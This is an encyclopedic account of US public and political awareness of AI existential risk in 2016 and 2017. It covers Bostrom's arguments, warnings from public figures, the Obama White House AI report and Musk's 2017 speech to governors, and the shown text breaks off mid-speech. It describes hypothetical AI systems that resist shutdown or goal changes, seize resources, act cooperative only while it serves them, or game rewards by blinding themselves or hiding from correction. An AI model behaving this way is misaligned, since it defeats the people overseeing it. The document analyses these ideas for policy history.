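# Public and political awareness of AI existential risk in the United States in 2016 and 2017

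## The warnings and who gave them before 2016

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that very capable AI systems could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's potential. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had discussed the idea for years before Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others repeated it in public between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015. It reached American politicians in 2016 and 2017, mostly through these public figures. Almost no policy followed, partly because the people who gave the warnings did not all make the same claim, and only two of them asked government for anything.

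### What the words mean

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom excludes a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years because, although both would be horrible, humanity could eventually recover. Mass unemployment also falls well short of this definition, but many people who heard warnings about extinction came away talking about jobs.

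Narrow AI, the only kind that existed in 2016, handles one kind of task, such as translation or playing Go. General AI (AGI) would be at least as capable as a person at mental work "across the board", in the words of a long 2015 explainer for lay readers on the blog Wait But Why. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

AlphaGo was the best-known example. In March 2016 this program, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself, and it could only play Go. The methods behind it had wider uses. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in favour of work on the risk, cites a DeepMind system that taught itself Atari games and another that cut the cost of cooling data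 centres, and treats this range of uses as a sign of growing generality. But Gates told Reddit users that computers could not yet read a textbook and pass a test, because they had no way to represent knowledge, as the World Economic Forum reported in *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017).

### The argument for the risk

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used two claims to argue that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without hating people. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill serves one end as well as another. A superintelligence could therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such a system would probably be easier to build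 than one that valued human welfare.

His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A system with the goal of calculating pi will calculate more digits if it continues to exist, nobody changes its goal, it becomes smarter, and it has better technology and more matter and energy to compute with. A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check the count and, with no other goal to pursue, to keep checking it.

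The argument then supposes that people build a system more capable than themselves, with a goal that differs from theirs, perhaps only because they stated it badly. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's later book, Brundage repeats a colleague's example, in which an AI ordered to keep everyone "safe and happy" might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The system would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or rewriting its goal, and a reason to take resources that people need. Because it would plan better than people do, they could not correct it. Good behaviour early on would be weak evidence of safety, because the system may cooperate only while doing so serves its goal.

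In a passage that appears in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker said this sort of story projected an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings but a poor one to Bostrom. Pinker's view that goals are extraneous to intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, and a machine that calculates pi could try to acquire electricity without any wish to dominate anyone.

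Doubts about speed do more damage. The step where people lose the ability to correct the system is much easier to believe if the system pulls ahead quickly. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as effort divided by difficulty, or in his terms optimization power, O, over recalcitrance, R:

dI/dt = O / R

At first, human researchers supply the effort (O). Past a crossover point, the system does most of the research on itself, so O rises with the system's intelligence (I). If O is proportional to I and the difficulty of further improvement (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises as fast as O, intelligence grows at a steady rate and people have time to react. The outcome therefore depends on R, which nobody had measured.

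Brundage, who admired the book, thought it "hardly settles the issue" and collected the objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so no single change could improve them all and no one project could plausibly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology predicts how fast it improves. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in machine learning, suspected that growing complexity might limit research, and that human brains may face the same limit. These objections make a sudden takeover by a single system seem less likely, but they don't address the claim about goals. No experiment in 2016 could have settled the disagreement.

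### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Although dense, it became a *Times* bestseller, as The New Yorker noted in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom was more guarded than his reputation suggested. He gave human-level AI a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and thought the results could range from extremely good to human extinction. But he did think catastrophe was the likely default if superintelligence was built without great care over its goals. Brundage pointed out that Bostrom offered little beyond general principles on what a government should do about it.

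Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons; The Fiscal Times (2015) traced his concern to Bostrom. He gave his best-known warning on 24 October, when answering an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium. In the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he hedges more than people remember. He said AI was probably our biggest existential threat, "if I had to guess", and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international. He also compared AI researchers to the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control the demon. He did not say when or how AI might become a threat. The demon appeared in that headline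 and in the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, but neither headline included the request for oversight, the one part a legislator could have used. Musk later took his concern to President Obama in person.

The British physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC on 2 December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him to communicate, which used a basic form of AI, and he said that such primitive forms had proved very useful. He said a full AI could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. He did not discuss the machine's goals, and the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* mentions no request to governments. The article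 also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge for "a decently long time". Carpenter was betting on a good outcome, though he granted that nobody could know.

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed at the start, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose founders were among the signatories; the total later passed 8,000. The signatories included Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, all three founders of DeepMind, and the heads of several large industrial laboratories. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* they ask for research to make AI systems "do what we want them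 to do" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", without using the word extinction. The research agenda behind the letter covered economics, law and autonomous weapons as well as long-term safety. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether the signer feared for human survival. Bengio, for example, signed, and in the same month he explained in public why superintelligence might never come. Four days after the letter, Musk gave $10 million for research grants in its spirit, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

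Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, voiced concern on 28 January 2015, during a question session on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* reported that a reader had asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned". He said machines would first do many of our jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and "a few decades after that" they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. He never used the word extinction. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) set the Reddit answer beside his remark to another interviewer a week earlier that he was not trying to "stop things or slow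 things down".

Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, gave the fullest statement in two blog posts, written about a week apart in late February and early March 2015. In the first, reprinted in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine need not be evil to be a threat, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm.

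In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted officials to watch for groups that were training such systems, and companies to show regulators from time to time what their systems could do. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get human intervention at each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. The first superhuman system would have to run under a rule against harming humanity. He also wanted generous research funding for groups that complied, and a new regulatory agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, and he said that nobody yet knew how to implement the rule for the first system.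 His proposal was only a sketch, and Musk had offered one sentence on oversight. Hardly anyone else was calling for regulation, despite the Dataconomy headline *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

People who accepted the danger disagreed about the remedy. In December 2015 Musk and Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new organisation that aimed to develop AI and spread its benefits as widely as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable in which the authorities post instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb to every household so that no one country can monopolise the weapon. The field was also tiny. In August 2015 GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million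 each. In a conference interview that June, Altman had said that if he were Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety, as Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015) reported.

### How to judge what an audience did with a warning

Each case from 2016 and 2017 raises the questions of whether the audience heard the warning, believed it, ranked it above their other concerns, and acted on it.

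People could hear that prominent figures were worried about AI without learning what worried them. In November 2016 the technology columnist Tim Bajarin (2016) opened *Here Are 2 Big Fears About Artificial Intelligence* with Gates, Musk and Hawking and urged AI experts to heed them. He had heard that the three men were worried, but he supplied the fears himself, which were criminals who use AI and robots that take jobs. An official who does the same may act energetically and still do nothing about existential risk.

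Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to voters or officials compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think of it. A person can tell a pollster that AI might threaten humanity (Monmouth University asked Americans about this in 2015) and never consider it when voting. The warnings themselves made it easy to defend giving the issue a low priority, since Altman said superhuman AI was "probably still decades away" and Gates expected the danger to come decades after the first wave of automation.

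Action here means a binding rule, a funded body or a standing official duty aimed at the risk the speaker warned of. Speeches, hearings and reports can lead to action, but they don't count as action.

These questions track a person or an audience, so they do not explain why a government full of people who believe in a problem may still not act on it. The political scientist John Kingdon has the most useful account of that. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy, describes three mostly independent streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with, often because of a crisis or a number that suddenly gets worse. In the second, specialists work up proposals, most of which die because they are impractical, too expensive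 or offensive to the values of those who would have to adopt them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. An issue has its best chance of action when all three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so an issue needs people who have a proposal ready and the access and persistence to push it through. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs.

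A known weakness of this account is that it explains failures more easily than it predicts them, because one can nearly always find a missing stream afterwards. At the start of 2016, the warnings had given Washington a problem to recognise, but no accident had yet made it vivid. The most detailed proposal was a blog post whose author called it "not nearly specific enough", and a presidential election was ten months away.

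## The Obama White House's study of AI in 2016

Elon Musk says he warned President Obama about AI in a private meeting in 2015. In 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led a public study of AI. In the resulting October report, federal officials mentioned human extinction, judged general AI to be decades away, and concluded that fears about it should have little effect on current policy.

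### Musk's private warning

Musk has given at least three accounts of the meeting. On 7 September 2018 he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he had been warning everyone he could. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors* quotes him as continuing, "I even met with Obama and just for one reason"; the line is garbled in The Singju Post's long transcript. Rogan asked whether the reason was AI, and Musk said yes. He added that Obama "certainly listened", although earlier in the conversation he had agreed with Rogan that nobody listened. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga*, published the same month, reported only that he had talked to Obama and that nobody had listened.

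Both remarks can be true if Obama listened to Musk and then did nothing. Musk told Rogan that the politicians he met didn't quite understand the danger, didn't think it was near, or weren't sure what to do. He had suggested a government committee that would first learn about AI and later propose rules, but it isn't clear from the transcript whether he suggested this to Obama.

The second account is a tweet from April 2023. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Musk wrote he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "to encourage AI regulation" and not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. The third is his April 2026 testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He dated the meeting to 2015 and said, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. A news item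 on the radio station Kastle FM's site adds that he claimed to have spent an hour on the warning.

The two accounts share the same core, but in 2023 Musk remembered asking for regulation, while in the reported testimony he remembered giving a warning. The difference matters because a warning, unlike a request, leaves a president to work out the response for himself. By 2026 Musk also had a motive for telling the story, since he wanted the jury to believe he was sincere about safety. But he didn't invent it for the trial, because he had told Rogan much the same thing years before he sued.

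OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk in court whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. The closest Obama came to confirming this was a remark to the magazine *Wired* in 2016, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making very capable AI safe, reprinted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about superintelligent machines. So he knew what Musk feared, and they had probably discussed it. But "all of us" is vague, and he did not mention a private meeting, a date or a request. Mollman notes that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, but does not say that this was the occasion. Musk probably warned Obama, but what he asked for is uncertain, and no public evidence links the conversation to the study that OSTP announced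 in May 2016.

### The workshops

The White House conducted the study through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In May 2016 the council chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on it, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, was one of its chairs. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the council's October report, records that part of the subcommittee's job was to watch for "important technology milestones" in AI. Most of what follows about the public process also comes from that report.

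OSTP and its partners held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July. They covered law and governance (Seattle), uses of AI for social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington event online.

At the workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June, safety mostly meant whether a system that works in the laboratory will keep working outside it. Experts at the workshops told officials that doubts about safety and control were one of the main obstacles to using AI in practice. If they were right, companies had a commercial reason to work on safety, whatever they thought about the risk of human extinction.

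Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the speakers. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper that several speakers mentioned. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none, or hide from people so that they can't point out new ones. It has to learn which stray objects belong to somebody without constantly asking. When it experiments, it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

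None of these problems requires a superintelligence, but the one with rewards is a small-scale version of Bostrom's problem of a badly stated goal. The robot that hides from people is also avoiding correction, though harmlessly. The paper gave officials a version of the problem that they could discuss without sounding strange, and they quoted the list at length in October. They summed up the list as a question of how to give machines common sense, which fairly describes the mop and the socket. It fits the hiding robot less well, because more common sense would help that robot hide.

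Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the workshop that because nobody could see clearly how the algorithms reached their results, the best protection was to write a long list of possible bad outcomes and build a test for each. The council illustrated the need for this with a photo-captioning system that had labelled pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla" despite high overall accuracy in testing. Checking how it labelled faces could have caught the error.

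Moore's method depends on people anticipating the failure and on the system behaving in the test as it will later. According to the argument for existential risk, the second assumption fails for very capable systems. Andrew Critch of MIRI told OSTP in writing that developers should not approach superintelligent machines with a "try-it-and-see methodology". He wanted a theory that would let people reason about such a machine before they switched it on, even for tests. He also thought machine-learning researchers should try to break their own systems more often, as people in computer security commonly do.

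### The written comments

OSTP had also asked the public for written comments in June. It received 161 by the 22 July deadline and published them on 6 September. MIRI later reprinted extracts from those that dealt with safety and the long term. Because MIRI selected the extracts by subject, they can't show how common any view was, but they do include what commenters who were worried about AI, and those who weren't, asked the government to do.

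Those who were worried mostly asked for research funding. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, listed four "shovel ready" topics. Two of them, oversight and the gaming of rewards, overlapped with Amodei's paper. The others were interruptibility, which means removing a learning system's incentive to resist a person who wants to stop it, and value learning, which means getting a machine to infer what people want without anyone stating it explicitly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that commercial success was funding more and more AI research while work on safety and policy was underfunded. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI said public funding could help researchers start work before serious problems occurred.

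Nobody in MIRI's selection asked for a new regulator or for licences. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI, recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts disagreed so much about the future and because AI could do a great deal of good in the meantime. He preferred incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race one another. Musk says he asked Obama for regulation in 2015, but OpenAI, which he co-chaired in 2016, asked for grants, at least in the part of its comment that MIRI reprinted.

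The sceptics included the main professional bodies. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's picture of superintelligence, and asked the government not to curtail research over false fears. Sven Koenig, for a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained about the media attention given to "celebrity non-experts". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. Soares had addressed that objection in his own submission, explaining that the worry is about machines that pursue their programmed goals "all too well", which does not require them to become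 sentient.

The two camps were closer on policy than this suggests. Smith, though a doubter, wanted a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. He also wanted the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them, and gave high-speed trading as an example of the danger. This was the closest any of the extracts came to proposing a restriction. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who was not a campaigner, wrote that narrow AI should go ahead but that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

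The council reported a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". Officials who preferred not to regulate general AI could therefore cite people who feared it as well as people who did not. In Kingdon's account, issues reach government only if specialists have a worked-out proposal, and in the summer of 2016 the specialists had proposals for research but not for regulation.

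### The Stanford panel

In September, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans periodic reports on the effects of AI, published its first one, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and sixteen co-authors looked at how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care, education and policing.

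The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It added that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. This finding covers only an imminent threat, which Bostrom and Altman had not claimed. Because the study stopped at 2030, the panel had little reason to examine a system that its members expected much later, if at all. None of the panel's seventeen members worked for MIRI or for Bostrom's institute. On policy, the panel thought that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition, and it urged governments at every level to acquire technical expertise. The White House officials cited the study a few weeks later and recommended, among other things, that agencies bring in senior technical experts before regulating products that use AI.

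### What the October report advised on general AI

The council published its report on 12 October 2016. Its 23 recommendations deal mainly with matters that agencies already handled, including the release of government data, self-driving cars and drones, automated air traffic control, fairness in decisions about individuals, workforce training, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. None contains the words "general AI" or "superintelligence". The council discussed these subjects in a passage of about a page near the front and again in a section on monitoring progress.

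The passage begins by distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. The officials saw a "broad chasm" between the two and thought that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had achieved little. The council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

The officials describe an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom had modelled, and write that it could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They note that the scenario had long appeared in science fiction and that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it. In a footnote, they call explosive growth far from certain and suggest that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passes the human level. They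 contrast these fears with a more positive view, which they attribute to many researchers, of intelligent systems that work as helpers and teammates.

The committee concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argues that the right policies in the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are well founded. In its view, the best way to prepare for the distant risk is to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and ways to manage the challenges they would bring.

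This argument is better than a plain dismissal, but one way it can fail is if some useful step makes sense only if the fears are right. The regular disclosures to regulators and checkpoints for developers that Altman proposed were steps of this kind. A government would have little reason to set these up unless it expected superintelligence, in which case it might want to start early. In the committee's favour, MIRI, one of the most worried groups in the country, had recently advised against broad regulation, so the two agreed on what not to do in 2016.

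The argument also fails if there is less time than the committee supposed, and the evidence in the October report doesn't fit its conclusions very well. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence broadly within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half the respondents put the chance of human-level general AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, an estimate that is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036.

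The council had reason to distrust the survey. It cites a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away, and another review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years out were rarely better than coin-flips. But the second finding also applies to a forecast that general AI won't arrive within 20 years, so the evidence is a much better reason to be unsure about the date than to be confident that it is far off.

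### Milestones and research

Given the uncertainty, the committee favored monitoring AI's progress. At the workshops and related meetings, officials had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI might be approaching, and the researchers gave three kinds of answer. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually and suggested watching for a robot that could do all the routine work of cleaning a house as well as a person. Others thought AI consisted of separate methods and would look for a single method that could do the work of several. The rest pointed to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to a different one. The council's example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.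 By 2023 a single language model could do all of these.

The council therefore made three recommendations. The subcommittee should monitor AI, keep its list of milestones up to date, and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. The government should watch for milestones in other countries. Industry should keep the government informed of its progress, including "the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". The council noted that competition might push commercial laboratories towards secrecy and make progress harder to follow, but it still relied on companies to share this information voluntarily. It also did not describe what anyone should do when a milestone was reached, which some of the rival proposals for keeping pace with AI tried to address.

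In the passage, the committee had called for research into how to manage the challenges of longer-term capabilities, but this call carried over less well into the recommendations. The recommendation that the government "prioritize basic and long-term AI research" sounds closest to it, but "long-term" there describes research that takes too many years to pay off for private firms to fund it. The case for this recommendation is economic. In the same chapter, the council quotes Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". An agency could fully follow the recommendation by funding faster progress towards general AI and nothing for safety. Under a separate recommendation, AI and safety professionals should build up a mature field of AI safety engineering, but it doesn't specify who should pay.

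The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, released alongside the report, went further. It made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. Under that heading it called for research on systems that might rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during evaluation and to keep their goals intact as they changed. Bostrom and MIRI worked on recognisably the same problem. The plan set priorities but did not attach a budget to them.

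### Dismissal or recognition

MIRI called the result "very promising", quoted the general AI passage almost in full, and found the recommendations on general AI reasonable. Its reaction was understandable, since the White House had described the risk of extinction in an official document, backed research on it in principle, and cited a paper on failed AI predictions that MIRI had published. This was a considerable advance for a small institute whose subject most AI researchers regarded as fanciful. MIRI was also judging the text against its own requests, which had been modest.

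Bill Hibbard, who had argued in a 2002 book for democratic control of superintelligent machines, was disappointed by the report. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had played it down to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

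Hibbard worried mainly about dangers other than extinction. He expected machines to take over every job, to manipulate people who had grown up talking to them, and to concentrate intelligence among those who could afford the biggest artificial brains. He therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He answered the objection that openness would help criminals by saying that the government should search for powerful AI systems around the world and analyse them, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee's central claim was that the right policy in 2016 did not depend on how seriously one took the long term. Hibbard's proposal is a counterexample, at least in his own case, because his belief that AI would change nearly everything led him to ask for something the committee had not recommended.

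The text supports both readings because the officials accepted superintelligence as a legitimate subject but deferred policy on it. The degree of acceptance would have surprised most people in Washington two years earlier. Yet the officials wrote that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". The closest they came to a binding rule, a funded body or a standing duty was the subcommittee's monitoring of milestones, which covered AI progress in general.

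### Obama's own view

Obama explained his thinking in the *Wired* interview, which MIT News noted appeared online the same day as the report. Futurism's *Obama* dates the conversation to August, so Obama had formed these views before the report was final. He spoke with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor. In an extract posted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Dadich mentioned Musk and Bostrom and asked how to protect "humanity at scale" from an AI that people could no longer understand.

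Obama distinguished specialised AI, which was already everywhere, from the generalised AI of science fiction. Inverse quotes him describing the science fiction story, in which computers "conclude that we're not all that useful" and either drug people "to keep us fat and happy" or put them in the Matrix. His science advisers had given him the impression that this was "still a reasonably long way away". Bostrom's argument does not depend on a machine deciding that humans are useless, which is how films present the risk. The drugging scenario is closer to his argument and resembles the heroin drips in the example that Brundage repeated.

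Obama told *Wired* that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term security. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three decades, or five, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to "figure it out". This was also the committee's position, and it assumes that the benchmarks will give enough notice. They probably will if AI improves gradually, but if Bostrom is right that a system could improve very fast once it did most of the research on itself, the last benchmark might come shortly before general intelligence itself. Obama had heard the warning from Musk and others and granted that it might be true, but he ranked it well below cybersecurity and left the response to a later generation.

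### After January 2017

The October report set a deadline for only one of its 23 recommendations, which was that the White House publish a second report, on automation and jobs, by the end of the year. Staff from five White House offices delivered *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December, ten weeks after the first report. Unemployment was the part of the AI problem that economists could measure and voters already cared about. The milestones had no deadline, budget or named official. The Senate held a hearing on AI in November, and Obama left office on 20 January 2017, 100 days after the October report.

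The recommendations had no legal force, so Donald Trump's administration did not have to follow them. Trump left OSTP without a director for almost two years. The subcommittee survived, but there is no public record that it revised its list of milestones or briefed Trump's advisers on the approach of general AI. It may have done so privately, since the council had asked it only to "consider" telling the public. The research plan had the clearest lasting effect, because Trump's officials updated it in 2019 and kept the strategy on safety and security. Industry remained free to decide how much to tell the government. The long-term part of the 2016 study led to no rule or dedicated fund during Trump's first term.

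Federal policy on AI risk shifted several times after Obama. Trump's executive order of February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, treated AI as a competition to be won through research, data, technical standards and training, and did not address extinction or loss of control. In October 2023 Joe Biden went further than Obama by ordering the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models, including any that might evade human control through deception, to report their training plans and safety test results. This made mandatory what the council had asked companies to do voluntarily in 2016. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies, including xAI, which Musk founded, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated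 Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

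## Elon Musk's speech to the state governors in July 2017

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk told more than thirty state governors that AI was the biggest risk facing civilization and that government should regulate it before it did serious harm. When two of the governors asked what they should do, he gave general answers. Prominent AI researchers disputed his warning within days. California passed the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI in 2025, and the speech had little visible influence on it.

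### The session in Providence

The National Governors Association, a bipartisan group, invited Musk to its summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, to talk about new technologies in energy and transport, not AI (*Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear at NGA*, 2017). Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, interviewed him on stage. Sandoval was taking over as the association's chairman and launching a year-long initiative, "Ahead of the Curve", on how governors could keep up with innovation. He also knew Musk through business, as Nevada had given Tesla $1.3 billion in incentives in 2014 to build a battery factory there (Rindels, *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*).

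*Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that AI took up only a small part of the hour. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Musk's early advice about regulation is mostly to reduce it. He said that regulations were "immortal" unless somebody killed them, and recalled old state laws that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every car.

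Sandoval then passed on someone else's question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs. KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reported that he was grinning as he asked it. Before addressing jobs, Musk said that he had exposure to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He said he kept "sounding the alarm bell", but people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots going down the street and killing people, because the danger seemed "so ethereal".

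Musk then argued that the usual way of making rules would not work for AI. Normally, he said, a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and the government sets up an agency after many years of opposition from companies. He thought society could tolerate that delay with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food because they harmed some people but not society as a whole. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and said it would be too late by the time the government reacted.

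When Musk came to jobs, he didn't clearly separate unemployment from the larger dangers of AI. He said that robots would do everything better than people, that he wasn't sure what to do about this, and that "this is really the scariest problem to me". It isn't clear whether "this" meant mass unemployment or something far worse. KPBS took him to mean AI in general. But he ended the same answer by saying that about 12 percent of jobs are in transport, and a governor who came in thinking about unemployment could easily have left still thinking about it. Some of the press also focused on unemployment. When a critic named Thieme called job losses "a different hell from the one Musk envisions", AIwire (2017) replied that it was the same one, and that the two men differed only in how much automation they expected.

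Sandoval next asked about the Model 3, Tesla's new car. He then invited questions from the other governors, and seven spoke. Phil Scott of Vermont asked about solar panels on cars, Doug Burgum of North Dakota about hackers, Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota about cheap gasoline, Matt Bevin of Kentucky about Tesla's share price, and Asa Hutchinson of Arkansas about NASA. Only the last two, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Doug Ducey of Arizona, asked about AI.

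### The evidence Musk gave

Hickenlooper, a Democrat, had written down the phrase about existential risk and read it back to check he had heard it correctly. He asked what Musk would advise a group of leaders to do about something so large. Musk gave most of his evidence in his reply. He said people had thought a computer would never beat the best human Go player, or would need another 20 years to do it, and AlphaGo had now "crushed" that player. He also said robots could learn to walk from nothing within hours.

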